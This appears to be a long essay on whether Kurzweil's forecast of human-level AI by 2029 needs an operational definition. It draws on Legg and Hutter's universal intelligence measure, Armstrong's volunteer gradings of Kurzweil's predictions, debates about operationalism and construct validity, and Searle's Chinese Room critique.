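Kurzweil's claim of "a million times more intelligent" requires a scale with a meaningful zero and equal units, which a ranking lacks. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which can scratch which, with talc at 1 and diamond at 10, but diamond is not ten times as hard as talc in any useful sense. IQ scores have the same limitation. They show how someone performs relative to other people, with the average set at 100, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. Calculations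 per second do have a meaningful zero and equal units, which may be part of their appeal.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They then imagine someone listing every type of task, scoring a system on each and combining the scores into one number. That number would depend on how much weight each task got. One set of weights might give a system 3.56, but another, equally plausible set would give a very different result. It is unclear, for example, whether seeing well should count. Finding objects in a cluttered room takes sophisticated processing, but people don't usually think of it as the same kind of ability as solving word puzzles.

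A defender of the single scale might answer that these abilities tend to be correlated in humans. Legg and Hutter report that standard intelligence tests all measure roughly the same thing, and that the results predict academic performance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel respond that a correlation found in one species need not hold for machines. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but few people would conclude from this alone that the models can do everything a person of average IQ can.

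But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also grant that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. So some comparisons give the same result however different abilities are weighted, and Kelly goes too far in calling "smarter than humans" meaningless.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains why. It gives the example of playing center field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major league center fielder is still vastly better at it than the post's writer, because they beat him at every one of those skills. In the same way, a machine that was better than people at every component of intelligence would be more intelligent, even if intelligence has many dimensions.

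One reader of the post objected that everyone knows which skills a center fielder needs, but not which skills make up intelligence. The comparison also works only when one side is better at everything. Until then, according to the post, machines will be better at some things and people at others.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter's answer to the problem of weights is to choose them by a mathematical rule. They start from a general definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

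Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols mean the following:

- **π** is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program. It receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It responds to each action with a new observation and a reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
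- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for most.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

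They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, a person might have to give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, where k is the position in the sequence, produces the same four numbers and then 58. People consider 10 the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

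Imagine that there are only two environments, a simple guessing game with a 2-bit description and chess with a 5-bit description. (Real chess would need a far longer one.) The weights are 1/4 for the guessing game and 1/32 for chess. A learner that picks up simple patterns expects a reward of 0.8 in the game and 0.2 in chess. A chess specialist expects 0.1 in the game and 1 in chess. Their scores are

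learner: 0.8/4 + 0.2/32 = 0.206

specialist: 0.1/4 + 1/32 = 0.056.

The learner scores almost four times as much, despite being far worse at chess. Legg and Hutter say Deep Blue would likewise score below a very basic program that can learn simple patterns in many environments. Unlike Kurzweil's definition, their formula distinguishes a chess program from a general intelligence.

However, nobody can calculate the score exactly. The full sum has infinitely many environments, and even K(μ) for a single environment can be impossible to establish. Someone with a 50-bit program that describes an environment would have to run all the shorter programs to find out whether one of them also describes it. Some of these never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all, so a program that has run for a year without producing anything might still produce the right description.

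The formula is therefore exact, but it is not an operational definition. Legg and Hutter accept this, and argue that researchers should define a concept as well as they can and then look for better tests of it. They suggest testing agents in a sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) developed an approximate test of this kind in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

A harder problem is that the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. The formula uses a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and choosing one is much like choosing a programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess has a very short description. If the two lengths in the example are swapped, so that chess takes 2 bits and the guessing game takes 5, the learner scores 0.075 and the specialist 0.253. Their order reverses, although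 neither has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this and expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large it can be. In one of their examples, 99.9 percent of the weight goes to an environment where the agent's first action determines whether it gets full reward forever or none. An agent scores above 0.999 if it happens to choose the right first action and below 0.001 otherwise. They also proved that with a suitable reference machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

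Leike and Hutter themselves call these contrived reference machines unnatural, but no one had found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that even with a fixed machine, environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex. So Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about arbitrary weights still applies, because the weights now depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine.

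The formula would not produce Kurzweil's millionfold increase in any case. It does not count how much computing an agent uses or how long it takes to choose an action, so a machine that chose the same actions a million times faster would get the same score. The score also cannot exceed 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1. Suppose a 12-bit program describes an environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Every agent then gets at least 1/4,096 from that environment alone, so no agent can score more than 4,096 times as much as another.

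### Better at every task

Kurzweil could drop the millionfold figure and claim only that machines will be better than people at every task, as he did in his October 2024 conversation with Diamandis. This avoids the problem of weights, because a machine that beats a person in every environment has the higher score whichever reference machine sets the weights.

But "every task" cannot mean every possible task. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment a computer could simulate and better in at least one. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent would do and punishes anything else. A game that rewarded typical human arithmetic mistakes, for example, would favour humans over a perfect calculator.

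Nobody would mind a machine losing that game, so the claim needs a list of tasks that people care about. With such a list, the claim is factual and could turn out false. Kelly expected it to be false because he thought a mind built to do everything would always lose to specialists at something. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages as long as human minds and AI are built differently. One lasting human advantage on the list would make the claim false, even if machines were far ahead at everything else.

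Beating people at every task would still not show that machines were a million times better, because on many tasks even a perfect score is less than a million times the human score. If a radiologist reads 90 percent of X-rays correctly, a perfect machine would be right only about 1.1 times as often. Counting mistakes gives a very different answer, since a machine that misread one X-ray in ten million would make a million times fewer mistakes than the radiologist.

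## The case for requiring an operational definition

Anyone checking a prediction about the X-ray machine would need to know whether the predictor was counting right answers or mistakes. People who want an operational definition from Kurzweil say his forecasts leave out this kind of detail. They argue that a prediction must rule something out, and that once a prediction's date arrives, people should be able to agree on whether the event happened. A word with several meanings makes this harder, because the predictor can choose a meaning after seeing the result.

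### What would count against a prediction

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) count a statement as a prediction only if believing it changes what a person should expect to happen. They relate this to the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of falsifiability, which requires that some possible observation could show a claim to be false. "No computer will beat the world chess champion before 2000" meets this standard, and Deep Blue's win showed it to be false. "Computers will change how people live" barely meets it, because almost no future would contradict it.

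They add that this is a choice about what to study, and they are not calling other statements meaningless. So their demand is milder than Bridgman's. Someone can believe that intelligence is more than any test of it and still ask Kurzweil what he would have to see at the end of 2029 to admit he was wrong.

A prediction with a date can still be hard to check. Armstrong and colleagues mention an author who predicted an AI "Omega point" for 2040. To check this, a reader has to work out from the author's paper what counts as an Omega point and, more importantly, what doesn't. Armstrong and colleagues recommend extracting the most reasonable falsifiable statement from a loose text. From the fictional conversations in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* between Kurzweil and Molly, a woman living through the coming century, they extract the predictions that people will perceive feelings in AIs and that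 people and AIs will get along socially over the long term.

A testable statement extracted from a prediction is often weaker than the original seemed, and the predictor may not accept it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A predictor who supplies the testable version at the start avoids the second problem.

Without an operational definition, a forecaster and a critic can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a prediction came true. Suppose "human level" has an easy reading and a hard one, and any machine that meets the hard one also meets the easy one. To use invented numbers, say the chance of a machine meeting the easy reading by 2029 is 80 percent, and the chance of one meeting the hard reading is 10 percent. There is then a 70 percent chance (80 − 10) that only the easy reading is met, in which case the forecaster can claim success by the easy reading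 while the critic declares failure by the hard one.

A forecaster can wrongly claim success without being dishonest, because people tend to misremember their own failed predictions as having been right. Armstrong and colleagues, who make this point, therefore advise judges to go by the words written at the time and ignore the forecaster's later clarifications. That is difficult with the 2029 prediction, because Kurzweil has described human-level AI and AGI in several ways and kept the same date for all of them.

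Forecasters also lose feedback when nobody can check their forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues review research on expert judgement and report that experts perform much worse when feedback is slow or missing. People who forecast AI already get little feedback because the machine they are forecasting does not exist yet, and a vague forecast may give them none even after its date has passed.

### How Kurzweil graded himself

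Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains more than a hundred predictions for 2009, and he graded them twice. In January 2010, Michael Anissimov suggested on his blog, Accelerating Future, that seven of them looked wrong. Kurzweil replied with his first grading, which IEEE Spectrum reported, and objected that it was unfair to pick out seven when he had made 108. He graded them again in an October 2010 report, which counted 147 predictions.

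| Kurzweil's grade | Reply to Anissimov | October 2010 report |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 | 115 |
| Essentially correct | 13 | 12 |
| Partially correct | 3 | 17 |
| Wrong, or about ten years off | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 147 |
| Entirely or essentially correct | 94.4% | 86.4% |

The book was the same both times, so the 39 extra predictions came from reading it or dividing it up differently. The score fell because the number of "partially correct" predictions grew from 3 to 17, while the number of wrong ones stayed at 3.

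How a passage is divided into predictions can greatly affect its score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who later graded the book marked the first statement false and the second true. That scores one out of two, but graded as a single prediction, the passage would be wrong, or partially correct at best, since local roads stayed conventional only because nothing had changed. Dividing a passage can also lower its score. If Kurzweil had described four features of the intelligent roads, his one mistake would have counted as four if each were graded separately.

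The "essentially correct" category covers predictions that had not come true by the end of 2009 but that Kurzweil expected to within a few years. Without this category, his scores fall to 82 and 78 percent. He defends it by arguing that he made his predictions for whole decades, and that his critics had usually said he was wrong by decades or centuries.

Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations per second) by 2009. A critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil replied that IBM was already building a 20-petaflop machine, due to start running in 2012. It would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest computer then in operation. Because a petaflop is a defined unit, he and the critic could agree on every machine's speed, and they disagreed only about how late a prediction could come true and still count as right.

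Kurzweil would apply the same leniency to his 2029 prediction. In his film *The Singularity is Near*, a computer character called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 but passes in 2033. Kurzweil says that Mitchell Kapor would then win their bet, but that his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct". This is a good answer to someone who thinks that no machine will pass for centuries, but it is less useful to someone deciding when to start a company, and Kurzweil began making forecasts to time his own inventions.

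Kurzweil's grades also depend on what he counts as a computer. He compares laptop and desktop sales to show that people mainly use portable computers, but he counts music players, cameras and phones to show that most portable computers have no keyboard. The second count has some justification, because his original passage was about devices that make phone calls and give directions. But he also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers "on and around their bodies", and he reaches nearly a dozen by including the printer on the desk and noting that many devices contain more than one computer. He adds that multi-core processors will soon take the number past twelve, which means counting each core as a computer.

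Kurzweil's report on his own predictions is good evidence for requiring definite wording, because he is stricter with himself when his wording includes a quantity. He had predicted that medical diagnosis would "almost always" involve a pattern-recognition program working with the doctor. He marked this only partially correct, because such programs were common but doctors did not almost always use them. He had also predicted that computer databases would hold patients' lifetime records, and he marked that correct. He noted that he had never said the practice would be common, and cited a survey in which 38.4 percent of physicians reported using full or partial electronic records. If he had written "almost always" there too, he would have had to mark it down.

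### Rennie's examples

John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, begins his critical article in IEEE Spectrum with a talk from February 2005, in which Kurzweil said, "By 2010 computers will disappear." Kurzweil predicted they would be so small that people would have them in their clothing and surroundings. This was false if taken literally, but it could be read loosely to mean that phones and other small devices would do much of what computers had done. Rennie points out that this was already happening when Kurzweil spoke. The BlackBerry smartphone had been on sale since 2002, and many people in the audience may have had one. The loose reading therefore ruled out very little that anyone in 2005 would have expected.

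Another example is Kurzweil's prediction that in 2009 people speaking different languages would "commonly" use translation software to talk by phone. Kurzweil reports that he knew of no such product on sale as late as June 2009. Apps appeared over the following months, and one, Jibbigo, became the top iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there. He argues that he predicted common, not universal, use, but he allows that people could dispute how common it was. He also writes that the technology was likely to become popular on smartphones in 2010, which suggests it was not yet common in 2009.

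Kurzweil defends his prediction about eyeglasses that project images into the wearer's eyes by reading it very literally. He argues that a few such displays existed and that he never said they would be common. Rennie finds this hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's complaint that critics give his words "myopic" interpretations. Kurzweil also reads "embedded in clothing" loosely enough to include a phone in a pocket. Either a literal or a loose reading is defensible, but choosing between them separately for each prediction will give almost anyone a high score.

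The dispute about computer chips was mostly about facts. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips, with circuits stacked in layers, would be in common use, and he told Anissimov that "many if not most" semiconductors were already of this kind. Rennie replied that they were a niche product, and cited a market survey's forecast that they would reach about 25 percent of the memory market by 2015 and only about 6 percent of the rest. In his October report, Kurzweil claimed only that most chips for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices were three-dimensional. "Common" is a vague word, but a technology forecast to reach only those shares by 2015 was not common in 2009 by any ordinary standard.

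Kurzweil objected to Rennie's article too, especially to the word "foolproof", which IEEE Spectrum admitted an editor had inserted without Rennie's knowledge. Kurzweil's more general complaint, that critics pick out a few failures and ignore the successes, is fair. One critic listed three accurate predictions and five false ones from a book containing well over a hundred.

Critics can also choose the reading that suits them. In 2012, a Forbes writer said Kurzweil was wrong to predict that bioengineered treatments would have reduced deaths from cancer and heart disease. According to 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), Kurzweil answered that the writer had taken bioengineering to mean only gene therapy, when it also includes the stem cell treatments that doctors were using to repair damaged hearts. An operational definition of "bioengineered" would have protected Kurzweil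 from that narrower reading.

### The volunteer assessments

Stuart Armstrong, the Oxford researcher who led the 2014 paper, wanted graders other than Kurzweil and his critics. He divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on the forum Less Wrong and a Reddit page about the future. Nine of the eighteen people who volunteered did the grading. Each received the statements in a different random order. Together they made 531 judgements, and one of them, Olivia Schaefer, graded all 172 statements.

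Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years, so a prediction that came true by 2011 counted as true. This allowance covers many of the cases that Kurzweil called "essentially correct". Armstrong's instructions to assessors, published in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), call resolving unclear terms perhaps the most important part of the job. Assessors had to decide what a reader in 1999 would have understood by a word like "routinely", and whether that reader could have profited from believing the prediction. They were told not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. Armstrong's example is "Two mighty towers will fall", which seems after 2001 to refer to the September 11 attacks but could have meant many things beforehand.

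The nine assessors' verdicts were as follows:

| Verdict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Cannot decide | 58 | 11% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |

The first two rows add up to 43 percent, half of what Kurzweil gave himself. (Armstrong adds the rounded shares and reports 42.) In a companion post, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong reported that a second group of volunteers, on the site Youtopia, graded more harshly, with 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. These volunteers could choose which statements to grade and could see one another's answers, so their result is less reliable.

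Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements of 105 statements, using the same five verdicts. Kurzweil did much worse, with about half of the judgements plain "false" and only about a quarter true or weakly true.

This time Armstrong also measured how much the assessors disagreed. He numbered the verdicts from 1 for true to 5 for false and calculated the standard deviation for each statement, which is roughly how far a typical assessor was from the average verdict. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, 1.4 if they spread evenly over the five verdicts, and 2 if half said true and half said false. Across the statements, it averaged 0.97, or about one step on the scale.

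The assessors disagreed most (with a standard deviation of 1.7) about whether computation was "everywhere" and a student's lack of a computer therefore "rarely an issue". Armstrong suspects that they had different ideas of "everywhere" and "rarely". But the next most disputed statement was that electronic devices had "fully replaced" rotating memories such as hard disks. "Fully" is not vague, and Armstrong considers the statement false. Some assessors presumably gave credit for a trend in the right direction, so precise wording would not have removed all the disagreement.

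More than 46 percent of the assessors chose "cannot decide" for the statement that people now "fully recognized" that the brain has many specialized regions, each with its own pattern of connections. Armstrong suggests that the phrase "fully recognized" was ambiguous, or that the statement was too obvious to seem like a prediction.

The assessors were unanimous on five statements, judging them all false. All five were about virtual reality or lifelike images of people who were somewhere else. One was that "the all-enveloping tactile environment is now widely available and fully convincing". "Widely" and "fully convincing" are as vague as anything in the book, but no such environment was in general use in 2019, so the assessors could judge the statement without defining either term precisely.

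### Loose wording and plain error

The 2013 figures allow a rough estimate of how much loose wording mattered. Suppose unclear wording caused all 213 verdicts between "true" and "false". Kurzweil would have scored 68 percent if they had all been counted as true, and 27 percent if they had all been counted as false. So the most generous readings would close 25 of the 43 points between the volunteers' score and his own 86 percent. The other 18 would remain because the volunteers called nearly a third of the statements plainly false, while Kurzweil called only 2 percent of his predictions wrong.

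This estimate could be too high, because "weakly true" can mean that half of a clear prediction came true. It could also be too low, because the assessors had instructions not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt, so some "false" verdicts may be about wording. Readers of Armstrong's post also suggested that volunteers might not know about the latest products and so might mark a true prediction false. The 172 statements are also divided up differently from the 147 predictions.

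For Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, error matters more than vagueness. Even if every intermediate verdict had been counted as correct, he would have scored only about half. An operational definition of "tactile environment" would not have made those predictions come true, though it would have made it harder to claim afterwards that they had.

Armstrong and colleagues consider Kurzweil's score of 42 percent impressive, even though it is low, because many of his predictions were specific and specific predictions are easier to get wrong. Someone who predicted only that computers would get faster would score 100 percent but tell readers almost nothing. They do criticise Kurzweil for grading his predictions so differently from everyone else, which suggests to them that he does not learn much from his mistakes. They advise paying more attention to his model of exponential progress than to his personal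 judgement.

They also think the model works better for some subjects than for others. They test it by asking whether it would still hold if history had gone a little differently. A second Black Death could have delayed European technology by centuries, so they reject Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns as a law of all evolution and technology. But they find it hard to imagine a technological civilization surviving the past fifty years without rapid growth in computing power, which is also the part of his forecast with the clearest units.

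### From devices to intelligence

Most of the predictions for 2009 and 2019 were about devices. People could argue about whether a music player was a computer, but once they settled that, they could count music players. Even so, two sets of graders gave the same book scores of 86 and 43 percent.

Two of the predictions for 2009 were closer to the subject of machine intelligence. The first was that interest in the Turing test would revive. The second was that computers would still fail the test, but that people would be increasingly confident of a pass within one or two decades, that is, between 2019 and 2029. Kurzweil marked both correct. For the second, he cited a poll of experts at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. The prediction may have been true, but the poll is weak evidence for it. The most popular answers were that a machine would pass in a quarter or half a century, in about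 2031 or 2056, both later than the period he had predicted. A single poll also cannot show that confidence was increasing.

In the same passage, Kurzweil describes the 2008 Loebner Prize, a Turing test contest in which a chatbot called Elbot convinced three of the 12 judges that it was human. The organisers' threshold was 30 percent, so Elbot needed four. Because the contest had a procedure and a threshold, everyone could agree that Elbot had failed, and by how much, without agreeing on what intelligence is.

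The unanimous verdicts on virtual reality suggest that the lack of a definition will matter most for the 2029 prediction if machines match people in some respects but not others. If machines are then worse than people at nearly everything, or better at everything, judges will agree however loosely Kurzweil has used "human level". They will disagree if a machine can do the work of most professions but not all, or can talk like a person for ten minutes but not for a day. Kurzweil's remarks about poets and screenwriters suggest that he expects a partial match of this kind.

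## The case against requiring an operational definition

Many scientists and philosophers think ordinary words are good enough for most purposes, and that tying each word to one test would do harm. Others, most prominently the philosopher John Searle, think "intelligence" refers to something in the mind that no test of behaviour can detect, so any test Kurzweil chose would measure the wrong thing.

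### Ordinary words

A forty-year-old man can predict that he will be bald by sixty without saying how many hairs a bald man may have. When he turns sixty, his friends will probably agree on whether he was right. Counting his hairs would help only in a borderline case.

Schwitzgebel, one of the two philosophers who rejected a single scale of intelligence, takes a similar view of AI. In *Defining "Artificial Intelligence"* (2025), he proposes that something is an AI if it is artificial and intelligent, in the relevant senses of those words. AI100's *Defining AI (Annotated)* (2021), part of a long-running Stanford study of the field, suggests that the lack of a precise, agreed definition has probably helped AI to grow, because researchers proceeded with a rough sense of direction. This is plausible, since if they had agreed in 1960 to define intelligence as skill at chess, they would have had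 less reason to work on vision or speech.

Philosophers object mainly to Bridgman's original proposal that a concept means nothing more than the procedure for applying it. Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out their objections.

One objection, which Chang takes from the philosopher Donald Gillies, is that if a test defines a term, nobody can call the test a bad one. If "human-level" meant fooling most judges in a five-minute chat, a chatbot that changes the subject whenever a question is hard might be human-level by definition, and it would make no sense to complain that the judges were too easily fooled. Kurzweil would want to make that complaint, because he insists on a "valid" Turing test. A test can be valid or invalid only if "human-level" means something more than passing it.

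The philosopher Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that Bridgman's rule would fragment science. If each procedure defines its own concept, a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer measure two different things, even if their readings always agree. Hempel thought the resulting set of concepts would be "practically unmanageable" and "theoretically endless". He argued that science aims at a simple, unified account, and that scientists often have to change their procedures as they learn more. By Bridgman's rule, someone who lengthened a Turing test from five minutes to two hours would be testing for a different quality, though they probably meant to test for the same one more carefully.

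Bridgman later accepted part of this argument. In 1938 he admitted that his statement equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far" if taken out of context.

### Temperature

The history of temperature shows how a concept and its instruments can improve together. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955), describes the early part of this history. People first got the idea of temperature because some things feel hotter than others. They then found that mercury expands when things feel hotter, that different observers agree on the height of the mercury, and that samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading. Eventually the kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of tiny particles, explained why mercury expands.

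People came to trust the thermometer more than their hands. A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one from the same drawer, but nobody now concludes that the thermometer is wrong when it shows the same temperature for both. If "temperature" had meant how hot something feels, people could never have used a thermometer to correct their sense of touch.

Chang describes a case where the new instrument was wrong. In the eighteenth century, the English potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of kilns that would vaporise mercury and melt glass. He noticed that clay shrinks at very high temperatures, and he based a scale on the shrinkage, with zero at red heat. Under Bridgman's strict rule, this would be a new concept that needed no link to the old one. But Wedgwood and his readers wanted to know how it related to ordinary temperature, so he used the expansion of silver to connect it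 to the Fahrenheit scale. The conversion put his air furnace at 21,877°F, more than twice the temperature of the sun's surface.

The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that, by Wedgwood's figures, silver melted at four and a half times red heat, or roughly 4,800°F. Anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red. Daniell was right, since silver melts at about 1,760°F. He could criticise the clay scale because "temperature" already meant more than the shrinkage of clay, and people connected it with fuel, fire and melting metal.

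The kilns also give some support to a milder version of Bridgman's view. Wedgwood got wildly wrong numbers when he extended the Fahrenheit scale to his kilns, and Daniell exposed the errors with a different procedure, melting silver. Chang takes from Bridgman the caution that people should not extend a concept to a new range without procedures to support it there. Bridgman also saw that once people attach numbers to a concept, they easily assume the scale goes on forever. This problem affects Kurzweil's millionfold increase more than his 2029 prediction, because people have plenty of experience comparing abilities near the human level but none comparing abilities a million times greater.

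### Construct validity

Psychologists who test for anxiety or intelligence have no single, universally accepted standard to check their tests against. Cronbach and Meehl wrote their paper about this situation, and used "construct validity" to mean how well a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. To establish it, an investigator describes the quality and how people who have it should behave, then checks whether the test scores fit that description.

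In their invented example, students' scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find correlations of 0.45 with how tense other students rate them, 0.55 with how badly they think after painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which is evidence that the test doesn't measure ambition. None of these results defines anxiety, but together they are good evidence that the test measures it.

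How well a test measures a concept is a matter of degree. Suppose a proposed test of creativity has a correlation of 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, and creativity as defined has nothing to do with knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that 16 percent of the variation in scores goes with arithmetic, so at most 84 percent can reflect creativity. If the test also has a correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, the same calculation gives a tentative minimum of 36 percent for the share that reflects creativity.

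A test can also become more trustworthy than the standard people first used to check it. Psychologists at first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its results tended to agree with teachers' opinions. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would have believed the test and looked for another explanation for the teachers' complaints, such as poor study habits.

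This approach lets scientists leave a word's meaning partly open without letting them claim whatever they like. If a scientist's test keeps producing results that contradict their theory, they have to give up the claim. But the approach works only if people mean roughly the same thing by the word. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks and another includes hidden hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test is invalid and the second that it is valid.

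People who argue about human-level AI are often in this position. Some include physical skills and others don't, and Kurzweil has done both. Another difficulty is that a test that works for people may not work for machines. Psychologists in 1955 did not have this problem because they gathered their evidence from people. Someone who passes a law exam can nearly always remember a client's name the next morning, so the exam doesn't need to check this, but a program that passes might not remember.

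### Thinking less of chess

In an essay for Kurzweil's 1990 book, Marvin Minsky argued that "intelligence" does not name any definite thing. In his view, people use the word for mental processes they don't yet understand, and they are less impressed by a skill once they know how it works. The word's meaning therefore changes as knowledge advances.

In *Our Concept of Ourselves*, a chapter of the same book, Kurzweil expected this to happen with chess. He wrote that when a computer could beat every human player, people would have to think more of computers, less of themselves, or less of chess, and that they would "probably think less of chess". He warned that if they downgraded every achievement in this way, they would have a lot of revising to do over the next fifty years. He has since used the example against critics who say that machines are not really intelligent.

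American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* observes that even after computers became unbeatable at chess and checkers and beat the best human contestants on the quiz show Jeopardy, it was still not clear that these systems together amounted to a thinking machine.

Kurzweil's complaint is fair when a critic names a feat, watches a machine perform it and then says that it never mattered. But people can also discount a feat because they have learned something. In 1990 it was reasonable to take championship chess as a sign of broad intelligence, because every person who could play at that level could also hold a conversation and cook a meal. Deep Blue played at that level but could do neither, which showed that chess skill was a poor sign of broad intelligence in machines. A critic who discounts chess for this reason should be able to name things that chess players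 can do and Deep Blue could not.

Minsky's account describes quite well how people use the word, but nobody could use it to judge a forecast. If "intelligence" means whatever people don't understand, a machine could stop being intelligent because an engineer worked out how it works, even though its abilities hadn't changed. Kurzweil has more to lose from this than his critics do. If people tend to discount whatever machines have just achieved, his best protection is to get them to agree beforehand on which achievement would count.

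### A science and a dated bet

Supporters of operational definitions can reply that scientists may leave a word's meaning unsettled, but people who bet on something happening by a certain date must settle it by then. Physicists had centuries to work out what temperature was. If Wedgwood had bet a rival potter that his furnace would reach 15,000°F by Christmas, they would have needed to choose a thermometer by then.

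I think this reply is right about bets and also avoids Hempel's objections. The potters can agree to settle their bet by how much the clay shrinks without believing that "temperature" means shrinkage, and they can choose a better thermometer for their next bet. Similarly, Kurzweil could say what result he would accept as fulfilling his prediction without claiming that this is what intelligence is.

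Written rules settle who gets the money, but the wrong person can win if the test turns out to be poor. Wedgwood would have won his bet with a furnace far below 15,000°F. The bettors also cannot improve the test partway through without reopening the argument.

Most readers of a book's predictions also want a rough idea of what is coming, not terms precise enough to settle a bet. Ordinary words are enough for that, as long as the change is obvious when it comes. But in the postscript to *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil wrote that computers would reach human levels gradually and that "no bell will ring when it happens". If so, there will be some years in which it is unclear whether machines are intelligent in the ordinary sense of the word, and 2029 could be one of them.

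### Searle's review

Searle reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books in April 1999, under the title "I Married a Computer". He assumed for the sake of argument that all of Kurzweil's forecasts of what computers would be able to do were correct, but argued that they had no bearing on the questions about consciousness and thought that people care about.

Searle relied on his Chinese Room argument, first published in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he intended it to show conclusively that digital computers cannot understand language or think. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with a computer program written out as instructions. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to work out which Chinese symbols to send back. His answers are as good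 as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

In his review of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Searle adapted his Chinese room argument to Deep Blue. A man who has never heard of chess could follow a rule book, exchange symbols that mean nothing to him with people outside, and win games. Searle argued that Deep Blue was in the same position, and that only Kasparov was really playing chess.

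He also argued that Kurzweil confused two senses of "intelligence". In the psychological sense, Searle is more intelligent than his dog because he can solve problems using mental processes that the dog lacks. A pocket calculator has no intelligence in this sense. People call it intelligent in the other sense because it gives them useful results, just as a piece of paper is a dollar bill only because people treat it as one. Searle accepted either use as long as people knew which one they meant. An operational definition based on performance would cover only the second sense, which he considered a metaphor.

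Kurzweil replied in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed that May, along with Searle's answer. He compared the man in the room to a computer's central processor, which is only one part of the system. He argued that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. "I understand English," he wrote, "but none of my neurons do." He added that a competent questioner would soon expose anything that did not really understand the language.

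Searle answered that the man cannot get from the symbols to their meanings, so the whole system cannot either. This answer is weak on its own, because Kurzweil's point about neurons was that a whole can have an ability that its parts lack. Searle gives a better answer in his 1980 paper, where he imagines that the man memorises the program and does all the work in his head, so that no part of the system is outside him. The man still does not understand Chinese. A defender of Kurzweil can say that the man's head now contains a second mind that does understand, but this is hard to believe without some explanation of how memorising rules would create one. Philosophers still disagree about the argument.

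Searle also pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of digestion to digest a pizza, and thought it equally mistaken to expect a simulated brain to be conscious. Kurzweil said that a properly designed artificial stomach could digest the pizza, and that he was predicting "functionally equivalent" re-creations of the brain. Searle replied that his calculator is functionally equivalent to him at producing the answers to sums, but does not produce the conscious thoughts he has while working them out.

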